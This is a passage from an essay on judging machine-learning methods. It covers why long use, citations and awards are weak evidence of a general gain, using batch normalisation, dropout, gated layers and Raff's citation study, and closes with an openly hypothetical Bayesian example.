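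*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also influence hardware, and recommends writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, partly to create a market for them. A method that runs fast on today's chips is useful to the people who own them, so an advantage that depends on the hardware is real but limited to that hardware.

The hardware lottery explains little of the success of batch normalisation. *BatchNorm ten years on*, a blog post by kyscg (2025), summarises a talk in which Sergey Ioffe recalled that Google first trained Inception on ordinary processors, which took a month. Batch normalisation cut this to fifteen days, and higher learning rates cut it to three. The method later became standard in image networks trained on very different chips. Residual connections depend even less on hardware, since addition takes little computation on any chip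 and their main benefit was a lower error rate.

### Forgotten mistakes and neglected successes

To judge how well long use separates good methods from bad ones, we would need to know how many useless methods also last, but we mostly remember the useful ones. We learn that a component is useless only if someone tests it, and the components people test least are the most likely to last by habit.

Dropout in the main training phase of language models was a habit of this kind. T5 used it in 2019, as BERT and GPT-2 had. Shazeer left it out, and his ordinary ReLU network, which had the same design as T5's, scored 72.76 on SuperGLUE compared with T5's 71.36, and 83.18 compared with 80.88 on a question-answering test. He thought dropout was the cause, although he had also fine-tuned the network on all the tasks together rather than one at a time. The 1.4-point difference on SuperGLUE is nearly as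 large as the 1.8 points that SwiGLU added. Anyone judging techniques by how many people used them in 2019 would have rated dropout above gated layers.

The learning rate that many researchers copied from GPT-3 was another lasting mistake. Researchers eventually corrected both mistakes, but these cases don't show how many others remain.

Good methods can also go unused for years. Researchers proposed the original gated layer in 2016, and by 2021 two papers had reported gains from gating in Transformers. OPT and BLOOM, two prominent language models released in 2022, still used ungated layers. Matrix-based optimisers such as Muon were also slow to become popular.

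Models that use only some of their weights for each token are a larger example. Narang and colleagues found in 2021 that two such designs, mixture of experts and the Switch Transformer, improved on the baseline with roughly the same amount of computation. Few well-known language models used such designs at the time, but 24 of the 29 models from September to November 2026 in Raschka's gallery do. Developers had some reason to wait, because these models need more memory and are harder to train. Low use may therefore reflect a method's practical drawbacks or a lack of attempts. It is strong evidence against a method only when many capable people have tried it and given up.

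### Citations and awards

Citations are a convenient measure of influence, but authors cite papers for many reasons besides having tested them. Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, asked whether reproducible papers receive more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) had concluded that in psychology, economics and social science, papers that failed to replicate were cited more.

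Raff found several problems with that conclusion. The statistical model assumed that citation counts have a variance equal to their mean, but in these data the mean was 438 and the variance 504,639. The study reported 80 papers, but its data contained 139 entries. None of his six reanalyses showed an advantage for papers that failed to replicate, and the other results depended on which database supplied the citation counts.

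He then modelled citations year by year, treating each field separately, and found no relation between replication and citations in the three original fields but a positive one in medicine. For machine learning, he used the papers he had earlier tried to re-implement. The reproducible ones received more citations, as did papers with public code.

This is mildly encouraging, but a citation count is still not a good test of a method. Among other limits, Raff's re-implementations did not test whether gains transfer to new settings. Popularity could also partly explain the reproducibility, because widely used methods are better documented. Raff also found that papers with more tables received more citations, possibly because later authors can reuse the numbers. Such citations would repeat a baseline's score without retesting it.

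Awards are better evidence of influence than of a general gain. In July 2025 the machine learning conference ICML gave its Test of Time Award to Ioffe and Szegedy for batch normalisation. The paper's title attributes the method's success to reducing internal covariate shift, an explanation that later experiments contradicted. Ioffe seems to have been well aware of the problem. According to kyscg, the award talk, "Batch Normalization: the right, the wrong, and the unexpected", covered the later research on why the method works.

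ICML also gave an honourable mention that year to TRPO, the learning algorithm whose results had varied widely between implementations. ICLR (2025), another leading conference, gave an award to the 2015 paper on Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives, and cited Adam's wide adoption and lasting impact.

These awards depend partly on citations. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organiser drew up a shortlist of eight papers for that year's Test of Time award from citations and scholarly reputation, then consulted leading researchers in each subfield. Those researchers may well know of removal tests that a citation count misses, but the process included no new experiments. Counting a method's users, citations and award as three separate pieces of evidence therefore counts much of the same popularity three times.

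### Two methods with equal use

Suppose a thousand language models use method A and a thousand use method B. Each method was introduced in a paper that reported one successful experiment. Five groups later removed A in different settings, retuned the network without it, and compared the results. Four found that A helped by more than the noise floor, and one did not. Method B spread as part of a popular recipe, and nobody has tested a network without it.

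As in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, assume that 10% of new methods have a general gain, and that each independent success multiplies the odds of a general gain by 4 and each failure divides them by 4. Suppose also that 90% of methods with a general gain would stay in such a recipe, as would 60% of those without one, because they do no visible harm. Wide use then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. All these figures are invented.

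| Evidence so far | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Original experiment | 31% | 31% |
| Use in a thousand models | 40% | 40% |
| Removal tests | 98% | 40% (none done) |

A thousand uses raise the probability that B gives a general gain by only 9 percentage points. One careful removal test in a new setting would change that probability far more, raising it to 73% if B helped or lowering it to 14% if it did not.
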